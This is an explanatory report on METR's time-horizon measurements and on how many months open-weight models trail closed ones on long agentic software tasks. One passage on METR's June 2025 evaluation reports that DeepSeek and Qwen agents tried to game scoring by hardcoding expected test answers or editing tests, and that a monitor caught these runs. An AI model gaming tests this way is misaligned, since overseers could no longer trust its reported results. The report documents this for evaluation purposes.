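# How many months open-weight AI models trail closed models on long agentic software tasks

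## What a time horizon is and how a lag in months is computed

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models on those tests have consistently been closed. The usual measure of the gap is a lag in months, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

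The lag matters for safety because nobody can take back a release of weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, add filters or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, people can keep copies on their own machines, outside the developer's control, and can often easily train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The lag is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the closed model can act first. Open weights also have benefits, such as private hosting and research that needs the weights, but people who want those benefits have to use models whose abilities trail closed models by roughly the length of the lag.

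Models attempt long software tasks as agents, which means they work over many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent might run a program, read the error, edit a file and run the program again. The scaffold (or harness) is the program around the model that gives it those tools, manages its memory and runs the loop of steps. Elicitation is the work of choosing the scaffold, prompts, settings and budget to bring out what a model can do. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, and a low score can result from a weak model or from too little elicitation.

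### From test runs to a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which makes models of very different strength hard to compare because weak ones score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people. METR reasoned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method.

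The measurement began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 come from a suite called HCAST and take from 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of a thirtyfold gain.

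The researchers timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

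The agent then attempts the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task and used METR's own scaffold for most models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current routine, which uses six runs. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then moves to a larger test set with a cap on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and on time. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. For open-weight models, METR also has to find an inference provider (a company whose servers run the model) that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

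Every run ends up as a success or a failure, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the runs. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The 50% time horizon is therefore h, the task length at which the fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at 50%. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

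Suppose an agent gets six runs at each of five tasks. It succeeds five times on a 30-minute task, four times on a 1-hour task, three times on a 2-hour task, twice on a 4-hour task and once on an 8-hour task. The fit gives h = 2 hours and β of about 1.1 (with natural logarithms). The same curve crosses 80% at about 35 minutes, which is the agent's 80% time horizon. In measurements by Kwa and colleagues, real agents had somewhat flatter curves, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

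The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. If the invented agent succeeded three times on the 8-hour task instead of once, with all other results unchanged, its 50% horizon would rise to about 3.2 hours, but its 80% horizon would drop to about 20 minutes. The 80% horizon would drop even though the agent is just as good at short tasks as before, because a single β sets the curve's slope for both short and long tasks. In a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors warned of this effect and described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". Below, "time horizon" means the 50% horizon unless a figure is labeled otherwise.

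### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

A model with a two-hour time horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them side by side. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging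 a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

"Human time" is how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, who is closer to a freelance contractor than to someone who knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on some repair jobs from METR's own software. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight, so a lag measured on software tasks may not carry over to other work.

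Estimates of a single model's horizon are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note, the writer admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Errors of that size are tolerable when measuring a trend over several years, but they matter more for a lag, which compares two particular models.

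### Three rules for counting the months

The closed frontier is the best score that any publicly released closed model had reached by a given date. There are at least three ways to count how many months an open-weight model trails it, and they can give quite different answers from the same data. The following example uses four invented models.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Closed A | 1 January | 2 hours |
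| Closed B | 1 May | 4 hours |
| Closed C | 1 September | 8 hours |
| Open X | 1 October | 3 hours |

Under the first-match rule, the lag is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one to the release of the open model. Closed B was the first to reach 3 hours, so Open X is 5 months behind on the day it is released. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses this rule in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counting back from the day the open model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model matched or exceeded its score.

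The last-beaten rule counts the lag from the latest frontier closed model that the open model outscores. Open X beats Closed A but no later closed model, so its lag is 9 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a version of this rule that allows for statistical error.

It is also possible to ignore the older closed models and begin with the score gap, the difference between the best open and the best closed model on one date. Here that is 8 hours against 3. Turning it into months takes a doubling time D, the number of months in which the frontier time horizon doubles. If the frontier doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). Setting that factor equal to the ratio of the two horizons and solving for L gives

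lag = D × log2(closed horizon / open horizon)

The invented closed frontier doubles every 4 months, so the lag is 4 × log2(8/3), or about 5.7 months.

The two matching rules put Open X 5 or 9 months behind, and the conversion puts it 5.7 months behind. The matching rules differ by the time between Closed A and Closed B because Open X's time horizon falls between theirs and each rule matches it to a different one. The choice of rule hardly matters when closed models come out every few weeks, but when they come out twice a year it can affect the lag more than the open model's own performance. The conversion interpolates between releases, but it treats the closed leader, Closed C, as if it had come out on 1 October, when it was already a month old. Adding that month gives 6.7 months, which is also how long before 1 October a smooth curve through the three closed models passes 3 hours.

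Under matching rules, a small change in the measured time horizon can also cause a large jump in the lag. If Open X had measured 3.9 hours, its first match would still have been Closed B, 5 months back. At 4.1 hours, the first match becomes Closed C and the lag falls to 1 month. Nobody can measure a time horizon precisely enough to distinguish 3.9 hours from 4.1. With the conversion, the same change only reduces the lag from 4.1 months to 3.9.

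What the conversion does depend on is D, and D has changed a good deal. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. For models from 2019 to early 2025 they got 207 days, or about 6.8 months, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. Late in 2026, METR's figure was about 3.6 months, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The newer figure has this effect on what a lag implies:

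| Lag | Open horizon is shorter by a factor of, if D = 6.8 months | Open horizon is shorter by a factor of, if D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |

If the lag stays at 4 months while the frontier speeds up, the difference in what the models can do grows. Using the old doubling time after the speedup overstates the lag. When the closed horizon is four times the open one, the old doubling time gives a lag of nearly 14 months, while the new one gives about 7.

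An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the lag, because it cancels out of the ratio in the formula. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

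Chance errors that affect only one of the two models don't cancel in the ratio of their horizons. METR puts the usual error on a single horizon at a factor of about 2 in either direction. Because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, it expects comparisons between models to be more precise, but only "a bit". With a doubling time D of 3.6 months, a ratio that is off by a factor of 2 shifts the lag by 3.6 months, which is nearly the whole of a 4-month lag. A lag computed from one open and one closed horizon is therefore a rough estimate, even if it is reported to a decimal place.

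### Release day and afterwards

A lag also depends on the date it is measured. The lag at release is measured on the day the open weights come out. The running lag is measured on any later day, and under either matching rule it grows by one day per day until a better open-weight model appears. For example, Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, comparing the same two models.

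The converted score gap, by contrast, stays the same while no new model appears and jumps when a new closed model does. Suppose no better open model follows Open X, and Closed D arrives on 1 January with a 16-hour horizon. The converted score gap then jumps from 5.7 months to 9.7. By that date, the first-match lag has grown gradually from 5 months to 8.

The average lag is larger when it is taken over every day than when it is taken only over release days. Suppose each new open-weight leader is 4 months behind on its release day, and a new one comes out every 3 months. The running lag climbs from 4 months to 7 before each release and averages 5.5, while the release-day lag averages 4. Epoch AI averages over all the days in a period, so its figures are running lags. Comparing them with release-day lags from another source makes open models look further behind in Epoch AI's figures, even if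 the underlying gap is the same.

A defender who wants to know how long an ability was available only through a service before anyone could download it needs the lag at release, preferably computed by the first-match rule. The running lag is more useful to a company choosing a model this week. Both lags are measured from public releases, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The closed developers' head start could therefore be longer than any of these rules can show.

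## METR's 2025 measurements of DeepSeek and Qwen models

METR published its first report on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in February 2025. It tested a copy of DeepSeek-V3, whose weights had been released on 26 December 2024, on a third party's servers. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a 50% time horizon of slightly over 30 minutes on 83 tasks, about level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. METR concluded that open-weight models now matched the best models of 6 months earlier, and that they had "previously lagged significantly further behind". As an example, METR cited DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, which did worse on most benchmarks than GPT-4, released in March 2023.

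V3 often failed because it kept trying the same action or wrongly concluded that it had a solution. METR suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 as a chatbot and done little to train it as an agent.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives R1 a horizon of slightly over 35 minutes on 76 tasks, against slightly under 33 for V3. The small difference surprised METR because OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had improved much more on GPT-4o. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. On RE-Bench, the suite of machine-learning research problems, R1 did only about as well as GPT-4o.

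This time METR said open-weight models matched the state of the art from 7 months earlier, but it did not show how it calculated the gap. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 7 months before R1. But METR had just placed R1 slightly above o1-preview, which is only 4.3 months older than R1. The weak research result may explain the larger figure, since GPT-4o is 8.3 months older than R1.

### Six models on the same tasks

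In June 2025 METR published results for six open-weight models in one evaluation. Two were Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other four were DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and an updated version of each, V3-0324 (released 24 March 2025) and R1-0528 (released 28 May 2025). METR's *Evaluation reports* page marks this evaluation and the two earlier ones "No company involvement".

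Each model made eight attempts at each of 131 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR also used the short, single-step SWAA tasks to fit the easy end of the curve. It accessed all six models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to the companies hosting them, and ran them in a scaffold called Triframe. At each step in Triframe, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three using the plan and three without it. It then rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average rating. The closed models had run in other scaffolds. METR took about one workday per open model to try to get the best performance from it, and expected larger token budgets to help little, except for Qwen2.5-72B.

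METR used a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini to look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, and set the scores of those runs to zero. It read the most suspicious transcripts by hand and found 15 attempts to cheat by R1-0528, 10 by V3 and 2 to 6 by each of the other models. In most of these attempts, the agent wrote the expected test answers into its code or edited the tests. None of the attempts earned full marks. Even for R1-0528, they make up only 1.4% of runs, so setting the scores to zero can't have changed its time horizon much.

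R1's horizon in the June evaluation was 26.9 minutes, down from 35 in March. V3's was 18.5, down from nearly 33. METR had changed the task set, adding the short tasks and many others. R1 still ranked between o1-preview and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was now much closer to Sonnet. The gap between the two DeepSeek models changed more. R1's horizon was about 6% longer than V3's in March and 46% longer in June. The small benefit from reasoning that had surprised METR therefore seems to have been due in good part to the March tasks. METR had warned at the time that the gap depended on the task set, although the alternative set it mentioned had made the gap smaller.

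The table puts the six models among the closed ones in METR's June data, in order of release.

| Model | Weights | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Closed | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.6 (4.3–16.3) | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 (4.4–18.1) | 1.7 |
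| **Qwen2-72B** | Open | 7 Jun 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Closed | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.2 (9.3–35.0) | 3.2 |
| o1-preview | Closed | 12 Sep 2024 | 22.1 (11.4–40.1) | 4.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | Open | 19 Sep 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Closed | 22 Oct 2024 | 29.0 (13.0–58.4) | 4.6 |
| o1 | Closed | 5 Dec 2024 | 39.2 (17.8–82.2) | 6.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | Open | 26 Dec 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 |
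| **DeepSeek-R1** | Open | 20 Jan 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 24 Feb 2025 | 54.2 (27.9–89.0) | 15.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3-0324** | Open | 24 Mar 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 |
| o3 | Closed | 16 Apr 2025 | 92.2 (46.2–169.4) | 20.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-0528** | Open | 28 May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 |

All these figures come from the first version of METR's task suite, TH1. METR has since moved to a larger version, TH1.1, and horizons from the two are not directly interchangeable.

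### The lag of each model

METR did not publish a lag for each of the six models, but one can be calculated from its horizons and release dates. The next table shows how many months, of 30.4 days each, passed between the release of the named closed model and that of each open model. The last column converts the score gap between each open model and the best closed model then available into months, using both the long-run doubling time of about 7 months and the 4 months that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the possible pace in 2024.

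| Open model | First match | Last beaten | Score gap, for a doubling time of 4 or 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 14.8 (GPT-4) | 26.8 (GPT-3.5) | 8.1 or 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 (GPT-4) | 30.2 (GPT-3.5) | 8.4 or 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 (o1-preview) | 6.2 (June Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4.3 or 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 (October Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4.3 (o1-preview) | 2.2 or 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.0 (October Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 6.3 (o1-preview) | 4.9 or 8.6 |
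| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 (o1) | 7.2 (October Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 6.3 or 11.0 |

A difference of a few seconds in measured horizon would change some of these lags by months. Qwen2.5-72B's horizon is 12 seconds shorter than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 is the first closed model to match it, and the lag is 18.2 months. If Qwen2.5-72B's horizon had been 13 seconds longer, the first match would have been the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the lag would have been 10.4 months.

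V3 is the opposite case. Its horizon is 15 seconds longer than that of the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a strict first-match rule excludes that model and gives a lag of 3.4 months. Treating the two as equal gives 6.2 months. The 15-second difference is negligible because V3's interval runs from 9 to 35 minutes, and V3 scores slightly lower than the same Claude model on METR's average over all tasks, 47.4% against 47.7%. Six months is therefore the more sensible figure for V3, and it agrees with what METR reported in February.

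With the 4-month doubling time, the conversion gives much shorter lags for the Qwen models than the matching rules do. The closed frontier advanced more slowly in 2023, and its time horizon doubled about every 8.8 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview. With that doubling time, Qwen2.5-72B's score gap converts to a lag of 18.5 months, close to its first-match lag.

The lag in the first-match column falls from 18 months in September 2024 to about 3 months in January 2025. Part of that drop may come from METR's choice of models. The only models it tested from before December 2024 were Qwen models, which may not have been the best open-weight models at the time. The comparison among the DeepSeek models is more reliable because they share a developer, a scaffold and a task set.

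### DeepSeek-R1-0528 in detail

R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, is the newest of the six and has the longest horizon, 31.2 minutes. The first closed model to reach that horizon was o1, at 39.2 minutes, released 174 days (5.7 months) earlier, on 5 December 2024. The last frontier closed model that R1-0528 outscores is the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 29.0 minutes, released 218 days (7.2 months) before R1-0528. A line between those two closed models on a logarithmic scale reaches 31.2 minutes at the start of November 2024, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

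The best closed model on R1-0528's release date was o3, with a horizon of 92.2 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons is 2.96, so o3 was 1.56 doublings ahead:

lag = 4 × log2(92.2 / 31.2) ≈ 6.3 months

A doubling time of 7 months gives a lag of 11.0 months. The shorter doubling time suits this case better, because the closed frontier doubled about every 4.2 months between the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. OpenAI's o3 came out 42 days before R1-0528, and adding those days brings the lag to 7.6 months. At the 50% level, defensible estimates of R1-0528's lag range from 5.7 to 7.6 months.

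### At 80% reliability

At 80% success, R1-0528's horizon is 3.8 minutes, the shortest of the four DeepSeek models, although its 50% horizon is the longest. The earliest frontier model with an 80% horizon at least that long is o1-preview, at 4.6 minutes, which puts the lag at 258 days, or 8.5 months. The most recent frontier model that R1-0528 beats is the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 11.2 months before it. The gap between R1-0528 and o3, whose 80% horizon is 20.4 minutes, is equivalent to 9.8 months of progress if horizons double every 4 months.

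A stricter success standard can shorten the lag. DeepSeek V3-0324's first-match lag falls from 5.0 months to 3.6 at the 80% success threshold, where its time horizon of 5.3 minutes is the longest of the six models.

The reversal between the two comes from the slopes of their fitted curves. As METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions, a model's 80% horizon follows from its 50% horizon h and its slope β:

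80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The published horizons imply a β of about 0.65 for R1-0528 and 0.94 for V3-0324. R1-0528 has the flatter curve, so its predicted success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The curves cross at tasks of about 12 minutes, where both models have a predicted success rate of about two in three. V3-0324 has the higher predicted success on shorter tasks, and R1-0528 on longer ones.

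R1-0528 may actually be less dependable on short tasks. METR had found in March 2025 that the original R1 sometimes returned no command at all, or several at once, and such mistakes can cause failure on easy tasks as readily as on hard ones. But the slope is hard to estimate. METR explains in its 2026 note that the logistic curve assumes near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there are enough to flatten it. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat and had generally lowered 80% horizons. The June 2025 figures predate that correction.

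The same note reports that METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting success against task length, and tested each by predicting a model's results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. With a shared slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the lag is the same at every level of reliability and R1-0528's extra 2.8 months at 80% would disappear. METR ran this check on closed models and the newer TH1.1 suite, so the result may not hold for DeepSeek, but it suggests that much of the difference between 5.7 and 8.5 months could be noise in the slopes.

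The 80% interval for R1-0528 is very wide, from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes. The low end corresponds to a first-match lag of nearly 19 months, and the high end to a lag of 3 months.

### How uncertain one lag is

Taken at face value, R1-0528's 50% interval, from 13.0 to 63.9 minutes, also allows a wide range of lags. At 13.0 minutes, the first closed model to match it would be the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would be 11.2 months. At 63.9 minutes, the first would be o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day, and the lag would be 1.4 months.

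The critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate even models with obvious differences in ability. On this view, the measurements can show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods, so they couldn't detect a lag of six months.

The naive range of 1 to 11 months accounts for uncertainty in R1-0528's horizon but not in the closed models' horizons. It also doesn't account for the models having attempted largely the same tasks. METR produces an interval by resampling. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the procedure many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tasks.

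Suppose one of these draws contains unusually hard tasks. R1-0528's horizon might fall from 31 minutes to 20. The same tasks are probably hard for o1 too, and its horizon might fall from 39 minutes to 25. Both horizons drop by more than a third, but their ratio is still about 1.26, so the converted gap between the two models stays about the same. METR resamples separately for each model, and its published intervals therefore include all of this shared variation. An interval for the lag itself would need to use the same tasks for both models in each draw.

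How much of the error cancels depends on the correlation ρ between the errors in the two models' horizons. Write s for the standard error of the logarithm of a horizon. The error of the ratio is then

s(ratio)² = s(open)² + s(closed)² − 2 ρ s(open) s(closed)

The published intervals imply an s of about 0.41 for R1-0528 and 0.33 for o3. With a doubling time of 4 months, the lag of 6.3 months has these margins:

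| Correlation ρ | 95% margin on the lag |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 5.9 months |
| 0.5 | ± 4.2 months |
| 0.8 | ± 2.8 months |

METR has not published the correlation ρ for this pair, but it says that errors on comparisons between models are a bit smaller than errors on single models. This suggests that ρ is above 0.5, if the two models have equal errors. A margin of plus or minus about 4 months therefore seems a fair guess, which would put R1-0528's lag behind o3 between roughly 2 and 10 months.

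The critics are right about models with similar horizons. Even with a correlation of 0.8, R1-0528 could not be distinguished from o1-preview, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1. R1-0528's horizon is 8% longer than the October Claude's, and METR itself sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Yet which closed model R1-0528 matches depends on that 8%. If it had fallen just short of the October Claude, the first-match lag would have been 7.2 months instead of 5.7.

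The objection is weaker for models further apart. The intervals of R1-0528 and o3 overlap between 46 and 64 minutes, but o3's horizon is three times as long. By the formula, a ratio that large falls just outside the range expected from chance even with no correlation, and any positive correlation makes the result clearer. METR's data can therefore show that R1-0528 was behind the closed frontier on its release date, but not precisely how many months behind.

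Testing two models on the same tasks doesn't cancel every error in the ratio of their horizons. Luck in individual runs, a badly chosen scaffold or a faulty inference provider affects each model separately. Some tasks also suit one model more than another, so a different mix of tasks can shift the ratio. This happened with V3 and R1 between March and June 2025, when the ratio of their horizons rose from 1.06 to 1.46 on a new task set. With a doubling time of 4 months, that change equals almost 2 months of lag.

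### Late 2024 or earlier?

METR summarized its June evaluation by saying that mid-2025 DeepSeek models had abilities similar to those of late-2024 frontier models, without giving the lag in months. Strictly, only R1-0528 is a mid-2025 model, since V3-0324 dates from March. The description fits R1-0528 well at the 50% level, where its time horizon falls between those of closed models from October and December 2024. V3-0324's horizon is slightly above that of o1-preview, from September 2024.

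At 80% reliability, the order of the two models reverses. V3-0324 falls between the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, while R1-0528 falls between the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which is closer to the middle of 2024 than to the end. This is a weak objection to METR's wording, because the data fix the slopes poorly. "Late 2024" is about as precise as the data permit, and it can fairly be read as a lag of roughly half a year.

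DeepSeek's measured lag grew between January and May 2025. By first match, R1 was 3.0 months behind at its January release, and R1-0528 was 5.7 months behind in May. DeepSeek's best horizon grew by 16% over that period, from 26.9 to 31.2 minutes, while the best closed horizon rose from 39.2 to 92.2 minutes. The matching rules capture only part of that change because they compare DeepSeek's models with closed models from late 2024 and leave out o3. By the score gap, with a doubling time of 4 months, the lag nearly tripled, from 2.2 to 6.3 months. The errors on these lags are too large to establish a widening trend from these two models alone, but the figures give no sign that DeepSeek was still catching up after January.

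## gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and the gap in METR's record since

METR measured two more open-weight models on TH1 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August, had a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a 50% horizon of about 58 minutes when METR ran it through the provider Novita AI. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model's release date as 6 November.

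The next table lists both models with the closed models around them. METR has revised its TH1 results by a few percent since June 2025, so some figures differ from the earlier ones.

| Model | Weights | Released | 50% horizon on TH1 | 80% horizon on TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Closed | 5 Dec 2024 | 41 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 24 Feb 2025 | 56 min | 15 min |
| o4-mini | Closed | 16 Apr 2025 | 1 h 19 min | 16 min |
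| o3 | Closed | 16 Apr 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min |
| **DeepSeek-R1-0528** | Open | 28 May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 9 Jul 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 15 min |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | Open | 5 Aug 2025 | 45 min | 7 min |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 Aug 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 27 min |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | Open | 6 Nov 2025 | 58 min | 12 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Closed | 19 Nov 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
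| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 24 Nov 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach 45 minutes, so gpt-oss-120b was 162 days, or 5.3 months, behind by first match. The lag is 8.0 months if measured from o1, the last frontier model it outscores. gpt-oss-120b also beat one much newer closed model, a June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40 minutes. This doesn't shorten the lag, because o3 had already scored well above 40 minutes.

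Kimi K2 Thinking was 6.7 months behind the first closed models to match it, o3 and o4-mini, and 8.4 months behind the last one it beat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its time horizon is only about two minutes longer than Claude's. If it had been about two minutes shorter, the first-match lag would also have been 8.4 months.

R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi therefore have first-match lags of 5.7, 5.3 and 6.7 months. Those differences are far too small to show a trend, given the error in each horizon estimate. If Kimi's horizon is off by up to METR's usual factor of 2, it could be as short as 29 minutes, which would make the first-match lag 12.5 months, or as long as nearly 2 hours, which would make it 3 months.

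At 80% reliability, gpt-oss-120b still trails by 5.3 months. Kimi's lag is less clear because some published copies of METR's results give its 80% horizon as 12 minutes and others as 15. At 12 minutes, the first closed model to match it is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the lag is 8.4 months. At 15 minutes, Kimi ties with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the lag is either 8.4 or 6.7 months, depending on fractions of a minute. The 12-minute figure is about a fifth of Kimi's 50% horizon, which is typical of the agents METR has tested, but 15 minutes would not be unusual either.

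### Kimi and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published Kimi's result on 19 November 2025, the same day as its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed OpenAI model built for coding. Codex-Max had a horizon three times as long. If horizons double every 4 months, that is a gap of 6.3 months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of Codex-Max. In its report on that model, METR drew on information from OpenAI about expected capabilities, training and elicitation. Kimi had been public for 13 days when METR published Kimi's horizon, and METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Any shortfall in elicitation would have lowered Kimi's horizon and lengthened its measured lag, but METR has not published anything that shows how large this effect was.

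The comparison also depends heavily on the date. On the day Kimi came out, the best closed model on TH1 was GPT-5, and the score gap converts to 5.0 months. The gap rose to 6.3 months with Codex-Max and to 9.3 months when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Kimi's first-match lag grew by only 18 days over the same period. The rise to 9.3 months deserves little weight because the interval for Opus 4.5's score ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

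TH1 had few tasks of the length needed to separate these models. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts just 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range that contains the horizons of o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Codex-Max, though shorter and longer tasks also affect the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's later TH1.1 data and found that an agent's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard curve would predict if runs were independent. An agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so six or eight attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at six or eight different tasks.

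The post also points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public. A developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raise its model's horizon without improving it as much on other tasks. The measured lag would be too long if closed developers did more of this than Moonshot, and too short if Moonshot did more.

One result from the same reanalysis favors the later measurements over the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI agents and compared that with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. DeepSeek-V3 and the first R1 have horizons within that range, where a modest improvement can produce a large change in horizon. gpt-oss-120b,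 Kimi and the closed models ahead of them have horizons above that range, where the relation between difficulty and task length is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so converting a ratio of horizons into months makes more sense.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that rapid progress had made much longer tasks necessary. METR added new tasks and removed some flawed ones, bringing the total to 228, up from 170 in the original study. It did not change how it fits the horizon.

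METR also moved its evaluations from a software platform called Vivaria to one called Inspect (METR, 2026). On Vivaria, it had mostly used two scaffolds, Triframe and a simpler one called Modular. A difference between a model's TH1 and TH1.1 figures can therefore come from changes in the tasks, the infrastructure or both.

| Closed model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 min | 11 min | −42% |
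| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 min | 20 min | −33% |
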